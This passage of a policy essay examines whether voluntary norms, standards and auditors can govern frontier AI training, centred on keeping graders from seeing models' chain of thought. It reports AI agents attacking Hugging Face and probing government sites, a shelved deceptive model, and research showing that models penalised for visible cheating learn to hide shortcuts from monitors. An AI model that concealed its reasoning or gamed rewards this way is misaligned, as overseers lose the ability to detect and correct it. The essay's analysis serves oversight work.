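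Pressure on OpenAI had grown by the time it paused training in September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers and technology experts were calling for slower development. California was investigating the company and served its subpoena the same week that news of the shelved release came out. OpenAI also faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

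OpenAI appears to have been less careful before the attack. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months beforehand while executives pushed for faster testing. The company had the same Preparedness Framework then as in August, which suggests that publicity and legal risk affected how seriously it took its own rules. But by August OpenAI also had a more dangerous model and had learned from a serious failure, and either could explain some of the change.

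OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to pause training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause could have freed some chips for paying customers, which would have made it less expensive than it looked.

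The fines in California's SB 53 probably did little to cause the pauses, because they are tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. OpenAI also went further than the White House was asking, since Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The pressure came mainly from the incidents, and from lawsuits, state investigators and the company's own staff. Some employees had resigned, and former researchers had issued public warnings.

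OpenAI's restraint is therefore hard to treat as proof that voluntary commitments work without law. A company that expects investigators to ask why it ignored its own framework has a reason to follow it, even if no statute dictates the framework's contents. A developer that delayed a profitable model when outsiders knew of no problem would be more informative. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI could perhaps have released it without anyone learning of the failed tests. But a deceptive model would have been a serious liability for a company already under investigation.

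Developers themselves doubt that they can restrain one another through individual promises. Anthropic said it withdrew its pledge to pause because of its rivals' behaviour, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with other companies. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for governments to change developers' incentives and make developers easier to monitor, alongside collective action by the companies.

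## Do developers adopt training practices that no law requires?

None of the joint commitments restricts how a company scores its models in training. If good practice spreads by persuasion, it should spread even without such a commitment, and in at least one case it has. No law in the European Union or the United States forbids a developer from grading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all try to avoid it anyway, although all three have done it by accident.

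### Why graders should not see the reasoning

A language model can do only a limited amount of work on a problem in one step of computation. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working that a person jots down during a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then reads it back and builds on it. Developers can also read this text and use it to catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive.

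The notes are informative because ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so the model isn't rewarded for making its notes look good. Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it writes in its notes that it will change the tests instead. If the grader reads this and deducts points, the penalty encourages the model to repair the program next time, but it also encourages the model to change the tests and leave the plan out of its notes.

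OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reports that when the company penalised a model's "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued. The model also learned to hide its intent, which made its cheating harder for a monitor to detect.

### The joint paper of July 2025

Researchers from rival companies made the case together in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Of its 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, six at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Some had influence over training, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But all 41 signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their companies to anything.

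Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs its chain of thought as working memory for tasks that are hard enough, and that people can normally understand what it writes there. The most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably requires such extended reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor would still miss some harmful acts, because they need little reasoning or because the model leaves out the incriminating part.

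They also warn that developers can accidentally spoil the reasoning. A developer might reward a model for keeping its reasoning short or for avoiding offensive language. People who rate answers may also see the reasoning and prefer the tidier version. Even rewards for the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

The paper asks developers to design tests of how informative a model's reasoning is, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. It does not ask for a ban, and it accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for much better behaviour. It also warns that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods.

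Developers have tried to keep the reasoning away from graders, a rule that is simpler, stricter and easier to apply than this advice. An engineer can check whether a grader received a piece of text, but colleagues may argue for weeks over whether a trade-off was reasonable.

### What each company said

OpenAI seems to have adopted the practice first. Pachocki says the company has worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI told it that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Some outside researchers thought this wording was too loose. A company could let graders see the reasoning for another purpose and still truthfully say that it had never set out to make the model hide anything.

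Anthropic took longer to settle on a policy. Its graders had access to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, apparently because the company had not decided whether to prevent this. That autumn, critics pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they trained against the chain of thought. They found the omission especially odd from Anthropic, whose report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough. Anthropic then clarified its practice for that model and for Claude Haiku 4.5, but apparently left the subject out again in its report on Claude Opus 4.5.

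By early 2026, Anthropic was reporting exposure of the reasoning as a technical error. In less than a year, it had gone from having no clear policy to treating the practice as a mistake, faster than most legislatures could have acted. Google has stated a policy too: it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Anca Dragan was one of the 41 people who wrote the joint paper.

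This is good evidence that a norm can spread between competitors without a law, though it covers only three companies. It was also easier for the companies to agree with the norm than to follow it.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in about 8 per cent of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected office work, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

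Anthropic had already found a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6. The error exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The company reported it in the documents it published with the model.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, responded with a critical article, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first technical error so that reasoning could not reach a grader again. It also guesses that several teams were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make this mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

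The larger error, which affected 8 per cent of episodes, should have been easy to find. If someone had read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes, the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. For rare faults, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a logged episode and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

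It is harder to know how much damage the errors did. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing, although it did not write this in its reasoning. The reasoning therefore left out something important, but the errors may not have been the cause. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doubts that the accidental exposure was the main reason, and suspects that rewards for good answers also shape how the models reason.

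Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the problem. It also concedes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the chain of thought, so the company had probably taken more care elsewhere. It is mainly concerned that as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models, people will check less of it themselves, and a similar mistake in a more dangerous model could mislead everyone about how safe that model is.

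### OpenAI's search through its old training runs

In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later discovered that it had not, after scanning previous training runs with a system it had built to detect automatically when a grader has access to the chain of thought. Graders had access to the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts.

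OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less informative, concluded that any effect was probably small, and sent Redwood Research a draft of its analysis before publishing it. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's test result, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused.

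The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader had marked it down each time, the average scores would hardly have changed, but the model might have learned to stop mentioning the wish. Developers would then have lost a warning sign without knowing it. Redwood's reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

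Redwood Research could not narrow this down much further, because the answer depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but Redwood still says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing favourable results. Redwood reviewed the work by invitation and had no power to demand information that OpenAI preferred to keep private.

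### Google's accidental experiment

Google's lapse did the most visible damage to a model's reasoning but had the least serious consequences, because it occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had penalized the model for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. It later returned to this run to estimate the effect of such pressure and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

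Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, but words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

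Google also did a comparable run after it stopped the grader from seeing the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. But one small run is not enough to show how much harm comes from exposing 1.5 or 8 per cent of attempts in a far larger run.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
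|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | One small run outside production |
| How outsiders learned of it | Anthropic's risk report, April 2026 | OpenAI's published analysis, after a scan of old runs | Google's safety report, October 2026 |
| How long it lasted | Training of at least three models | Part of the training of several models | One run |
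| Outside review | Redwood Research, after publication | Redwood Research, before publication | None known |
| What followed | Redwood proposed random and automated checks | OpenAI has a system to detect new cases | Google removed the grader's view of the reasoning |

### Breaches that nobody intended

By 2026 all three companies wanted to keep graders from seeing their models' reasoning, so persuading them further would have achieved little, but they lacked reliable ways to check their own work. A fine could not have deterred a breach the company did not know about, though the prospect of a fine might have persuaded Anthropic to spend those two person-weeks earlier.

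A fine could also have made matters worse. OpenAI found its lapse by searching for old mistakes, and a company that expected a fine for each one might not search. This is a fair argument for leaving such a norm to voluntary disclosure, at least while developers are still learning how to follow it.

But when disclosure is voluntary, outsiders depend on the company to report its own lapses. Redwood's staff, who know this subject as well as almost anyone outside the developers, praised OpenAI for avoiding a mistake it had already made. It is hard to tell from a finished model how it was trained, so a developer that found a lapse and kept quiet would look the same to them as one that had never had a lapse. The three companies with known breaches may simply be the ones that looked hardest and published what they found.

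Better public tests would help a little. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what appears in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. Outsiders can learn from such a test that a model's reasoning deserves less trust, but not whether a grader saw that reasoning during training.

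### Why persuasion worked here

Following the norm takes careful software and some checking but hardly any extra computing power, because a grader can usually score an answer without seeing the reasoning. The developer also benefits directly, since readable reasoning helps its staff find faulty tests and notice when a model is cheating. A company therefore loses little by following the norm while its rivals ignore it. Anthropic would have lost far more by keeping its pledge to pause, which it withdrew.

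Developers also had reason to trust the evidence, because OpenAI had published an experiment on its own models that showed a method failing, and Google later saw a similar result in its own training. Developers could more easily have dismissed the same claim from a regulator without access to a frontier model.

People inside the companies also cared about the result. Several people who wrote the joint paper held senior research posts, and Redwood Research had heard that some OpenAI staff put a lot of effort into protecting the chain of thought. Outside experts added pressure by asking precise questions in public. Anthropic clarified its policy after such criticism, and OpenAI gave more information after Redwood asked for it.

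Few training practices have all these advantages. Persuasion probably works much less well when a practice is expensive, when it mostly benefits people outside the company, or when experts disagree about whether it helps. It will probably also weaken as more companies reach the frontier, because newcomers may not belong to the same research community or care what its members think of them.

### When restraint became expensive

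A test with more money at stake came in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its Astra model. A model using this technique runs the same internal layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique can make a model considerably cheaper to run, at a time when many business customers are complaining about cost.

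A developer could use recurrent depth without breaking the norm against grading the chain of thought and still end up with a model that writes down too little of its reasoning to monitor. Voluntary norms, like statutes, can therefore fall behind a change of method. Korbak and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2025 and suggested that a developer considering such a design should weigh the loss of monitorability and document its decision when it releases the model.

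Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would save money from the new design, but some of the harm from less readable reasoning would fall on the victims of future incidents and the people investigating them.

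Pachocki replied within about a day. He said that OpenAI still cared deeply about monitoring, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Hashim explains, a model with that limit would still have to write down much of its reasoning. The quick reply suggests that peer pressure still mattered, and it may also have led OpenAI to limit its use of the technique. But outsiders had only the company's word for the figure. When Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

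Pachocki also said he wanted to keep inaccurate reports from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models, according to *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing similar techniques. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who credits OpenAI and Anthropic with establishing a "taboo" against weakening the chain of thought, but thinks laws might be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom".

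The hypothetical ban on scoring the chain of thought would not cover recurrent depth, and it could block a promising remedy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to make their reasoning more useful to a monitor. This improved monitorability whether or not a model's reasoning had already deteriorated, although it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training. The method has to assess the reasoning in some way, so a ban applied literally might make it illegal. Developers could revise a voluntary norm within weeks to allow it, but they would then need to distinguish rewards that make the reasoning more informative from rewards that only make it look better. The penalty in Google's small run shows how easily a well-meant reward can have the wrong effect.

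## Can industry standards and outside auditors move faster than law?

Developers who want to protect the chain of thought have to agree on which rewards are acceptable, and somebody has to check that they keep to the agreement. Companies in older industries write such agreements as technical standards and hire outside auditors to check compliance. Supporters of soft law expect AI companies to do the same, sooner than a legislature could. But the first European standard for the AI Act took about as long as the Act itself. An industry body has worked much faster, though its advice leaves developers a lot of discretion.

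### How a standard is made

Committees usually write standards. In the EU, the process often starts when the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, for a standard to support a particular law. Experts in working groups then negotiate a draft until they broadly agree. The national bodies open the draft to public comment and normally hold a final vote. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

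All this takes an average of 6.1 years from request to listing, according to an evaluation cited in CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026). Drafting alone took 3.1 years for standards that originated in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on international ones. In 3.1 years, a developer that revised its post-training every six weeks would make about 27 revisions.

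The AI committee has members from more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profits, and AI Office staff attend its working groups, according to a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, nevertheless calls Europe's AI standards bodies "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". A large company can more easily spare an expert for years of meetings. A committee on frontier training would probably be even more skewed, because most people who know how to write a precise rule about rewards work for the developers.

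Outsiders also find it hard to see who argued for what. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in April 2026 about a complaint that the public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. In November she asked the Commission for improvements, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complaint is more serious because these standards have legal effects and deal with fundamental rights as well as technical matters. A campaigner quoted by Euronews (2025) called it "deeply problematic" to delegate such policy to a private body.

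### How a standard gains force

Companies can ignore a standard unless a law, a customer, an insurer or a court gives them a reason to follow it. In the EU, a company that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements.

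California's SB 53 ties the law to standards more loosely. It requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the legal summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If a developer promised in its framework to follow a particular standard on graders, that promise would be as enforceable as the rest of the framework.

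Customers can enforce a standard through contracts, for example by refusing to buy an AI agent without a certain certificate. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for health and defence. An insurer that covers damage from AI could likewise require an audit as a condition of cover. Some insurers want to exclude such damage, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. An insurer that excludes AI damage has little reason to care how a developer trains its models. Even one that covers it might ask only for tests of the finished product.

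Courts use standards to decide what reasonable care means. If a developer's agents broke into a hospital's computers and the hospital sued for negligence, the court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable company. A widely used standard would be good evidence of what careful companies do. Under SB 813, a California law of September 2026, an audit against a standard identified under that law is relevant to such a case but not conclusive, so a developer with a favourable audit could still lose.

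### Why the European standards were late

The Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final text, and set a deadline of April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work was behind schedule. The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when duties were to begin for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Companies would have had almost no time to adopt the standards before having to comply.

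The committee blamed the technical difficulty, the time needed to build consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and that some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international work.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures the two organisations took that October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saved time but gave up some of the consultation that makes a standard broadly acceptable.

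They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Adoption came about 41 months after the Commission's request, much faster than the EU average. But the AI Act itself took about as long, roughly 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force. EN 18286 also has little to do with frontier training. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers matters such as governance and documentation at companies that provide high-risk systems.

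By then legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The duties for general-purpose models, which rely on the Code of Practice rather than these standards, went ahead on time.

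The Commission proposed this amendment in November 2025, and it took effect in July 2026. In those eight months, legislators also agreed to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because postponing a duty and banning an obviously harmful product are easier than writing a technical standard from scratch. Even so, a legislature can sometimes change a binding rule faster than experts can agree on the standard behind it.

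The European Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which is about the time between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan includes firmer deadlines and clearer rules on "common specifications", which substitute for standards that are not ready.

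### Faster bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't need to consult 20 countries before it publishes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, or about two every three months. Judging by their titles, most are about testing, security and risk thresholds. Three clearly concern training: measuring training compute (May 2024), preserving the chain of thought (January 2026) and "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission (February 2026).

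The Forum published its brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), only six months after the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues. The brief advises developers, "all else equal", not to train the reasoning to "look nice". It also advises them to prefer designs in which a model has to write down long reasoning, at least until researchers have other tools that are as informative. It doesn't recommend that companies publish the raw reasoning, because they might then feel pressure to clean it up.

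The Forum adds that other considerations may outweigh this advice. For example, rewarding each step of a model's reasoning might improve safety, even though it means training on the chain of thought. The exception is sensible, but an auditor could hardly find a developer in breach of a norm that applies only when all else is equal. When OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in Astra, eight months after the brief, it could have argued that lower running costs meant all else was not equal. Competitors can probably agree on such a text quickly because it lets each of them decide the hard cases.

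The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and developers follow its guidance voluntarily. The Forum's list of public comments gives some idea of what CAISI and NIST have worked on. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor asked about chemical and biological models. By September 2025 NIST had outlined a standard for testing AI, and by March 2026 CAISI was asking how to secure AI agents. None of this work was mainly about how developers train their models.

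| Document | Time taken | Relevance to training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | About 40 months, from proposal to entry into force | Requires developers to document their training methods |
| EN 18286 | About 41 months, from request to legal effect | Covers quality management for high-risk systems |
| Digital Omnibus | About 8 months, from proposal to entry into force | Mostly changes deadlines and other duties |
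| Code of Practice | Around a year to write | Asks for reports on how developers trained their most capable models |
| Forum's brief on the chain of thought | 6 months after the joint paper | Advises on rewards and model design, with broad exceptions |

### What an outside auditor would do

An auditor of a frontier developer would check the company's claims against evidence the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction. The auditor would also compare the developer's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

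They think auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. A developer might have a well-controlled public chatbot while its staff use an experimental model with far more access to the company's computers. Or it might protect customers' accounts well but leave its training servers exposed. An audit of only OpenAI's released products would have missed one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because OpenAI had not released it.

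An auditor's access limits what they can find out about training. The table applies the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed to the hypothetical ban on scoring a model's chain of thought.

| Level of assurance | Access to training | What the auditor could establish about the ban | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Staff statements about the training process | Whether the company claims to comply | Yes |
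| Moderate | Samples of training logs, some training data, internal documents and interviews | Whether a widespread breach appears in the logs | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| High | All models, detailed logs and the right to investigate any concern | Whether there was a breach in any part of the training the auditor examined | Not yet |
| Very high | Continuous verification of models, chips and decisions | Whether the company was hiding a breach | Not yet |

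Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a starting point for frontier AI generally and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The difference matters for training practices. Before Anthropic found its larger grading error, its staff could honestly have told an auditor that they kept the reasoning from graders, but a random sample of the logs would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

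Auditors can't repeat a full audit every time a developer changes its methods. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might find that graders never see the model's reasoning, on the condition that the grading code stays the same. That finding would lapse as soon as an engineer changed the code. The developer would then need a new check of the grader, but not a new audit of the whole company.

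### Who pays, and what happens after a bad finding

The company under audit usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

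A non-profit auditor can still depend financially on the developer it investigates. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the California State Senate. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. An investigator that needs free credits on this scale has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and a closely related model might miss the same things as the models under investigation, though neither fact proves that METR was biased.

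After a bad finding, the company could correct factual errors and fix the problem before the auditor published anything. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary. But a private auditor could not order the developer to stop a training run, so the consequences would depend on whether a customer, an insurer or an authority acted on the report. In Illinois, for example, the yearly audits will check compliance with a law that the Attorney General can enforce.

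### Who counts as an auditor?

The White House Accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls being assessed, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai also worries that a developer could press its auditor to soften a finding.

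Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if the Accord required accreditation. But the Accord does lack rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors and independent reviews of their work, and sees progress in a new service that combines an established security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

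Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Strict entry requirements would have a drawback, though, because few people can do this work. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's staff, which is itself small.

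### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules for the company and check that it follows them. If training methods changed, the regulator could rewrite its rules without waiting for a legislature.

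An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), uses the example of commercial drones and attacks that trick their software. The government sets a measurable standard for how well drones must resist such attacks. One private regulator might test every drone itself, while another might require manufacturers to run software that reports attacks. Manufacturers choose between the regulators, and the government audits both and can compare their data.

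Companies may look for the most lenient regulator, but Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators can't compete by lowering standards, because each must achieve the required outcomes to keep its licence. They can compete only on matters such as cost and convenience. This is a good answer where the government can measure the outcomes often, as it could with attacks on drones.

Judging regulators by their clients' safety records is less convincing for the worst harms from frontier AI, which a government hopes never to see. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 3 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 86 per cent chance. The government probably couldn't tell them apart, despite the threefold difference in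 risk. It might learn more by testing the regulators directly, for example by having developers plant false entries in their training records and seeing which inspectors noticed.

The small number of frontier developers also gives them bargaining power over private regulators. If four regulators served eight developers, each would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income. A regulator might then hesitate to fail a client, even if the government could revoke the regulator's licence for being too lenient.

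American states have begun to adopt a weaker version of the idea, built on "independent verification organizations". In 2025 California considered an early form of SB 813, which would have given companies some protection from liability if they obtained a certificate from one of them (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The bill stalled that year. The version Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 gives no such protection. Companies therefore have much less to gain from finding a lenient verifier, but they also have much less reason to hire one at all.

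Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest. Developers don't have to use a verifier. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes such schemes, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar one and that Connecticut's legislature has approved a voluntary pilot.

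These laws don't require companies to take part or verifiers to achieve any measured outcome, though Hadfield and Clark's proposal included both requirements to prevent leniency. California's verifiers must report to the legislature on their methods and funding, but not until at least a year after the state designates them. If the agency takes until its deadline, the first reports will arrive in 2029.

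## Can binding rules be written to survive a change of method?

Standards and private verifiers may arrive late, and companies can rewrite their voluntary rules whenever they like. Legislators who want firmer control have to write duties that still make sense after developers change how they train. They can do this in several ways, which are easier to compare using a single example.

Suppose an inspector visits a developer every January. In March, the developer replaces its reinforcement-learning method. Previously, a program scored only the model's final answers, but now a second model also scores each step of the written reasoning. This makes the model better at long tasks, but it also rewards the model for leaving out reasoning that would lose points. The new method needs little extra computing power. Customers receive the retrained model in April, nine months before the next inspection.

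### Goals instead of methods

A legislature can set a goal and let each developer choose how to reach it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such principles, for example a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, for example a duty to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. If legislators had passed that rule in 2024, a developer that later found a safer technique would still have had to use the old one, whereas the principle would have let it switch.

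The EU's AI Act relies on a principle when it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a British regulator that would enforce three principles. Companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators and users. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that companies might leave a market as small as Britain's if it required them to do more than they already do.

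In the example, the developer has the same general duty of safety in March as in January, so it can't escape the law by changing its method. But that duty doesn't require it to disclose the change, and the regulator probably wouldn't find out until the following January. To punish the developer, the regulator would then have to prove that the new scoring had made the model unacceptably dangerous. The developer could answer with evidence that scoring each step improves safety, and the case would depend on expert opinion about a technique less than a year old.

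Principles are therefore hardest for regulators to apply when they know the least. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise, but think they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. They recommend starting with principles under close supervision, quickly building up the regulator's staff and skills, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They concede that more specific rules might be better from the start if their assumptions are wrong, for example if developers can't cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

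Legislators can also require developers to make sure that people can monitor what a model is doing. This rule would be narrower than "safe and secure" but would not name a technique. It could cover the new scoring method and recurrent depth, which the hypothetical ban on scoring the chain of thought would miss. The regulator would still need a reliable test of whether a model can be monitored, and such tests are new.

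### Rules that follow the company

A compute threshold selects models for regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would select companies instead. Their sample text covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The law could then address all the company's risky activities, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

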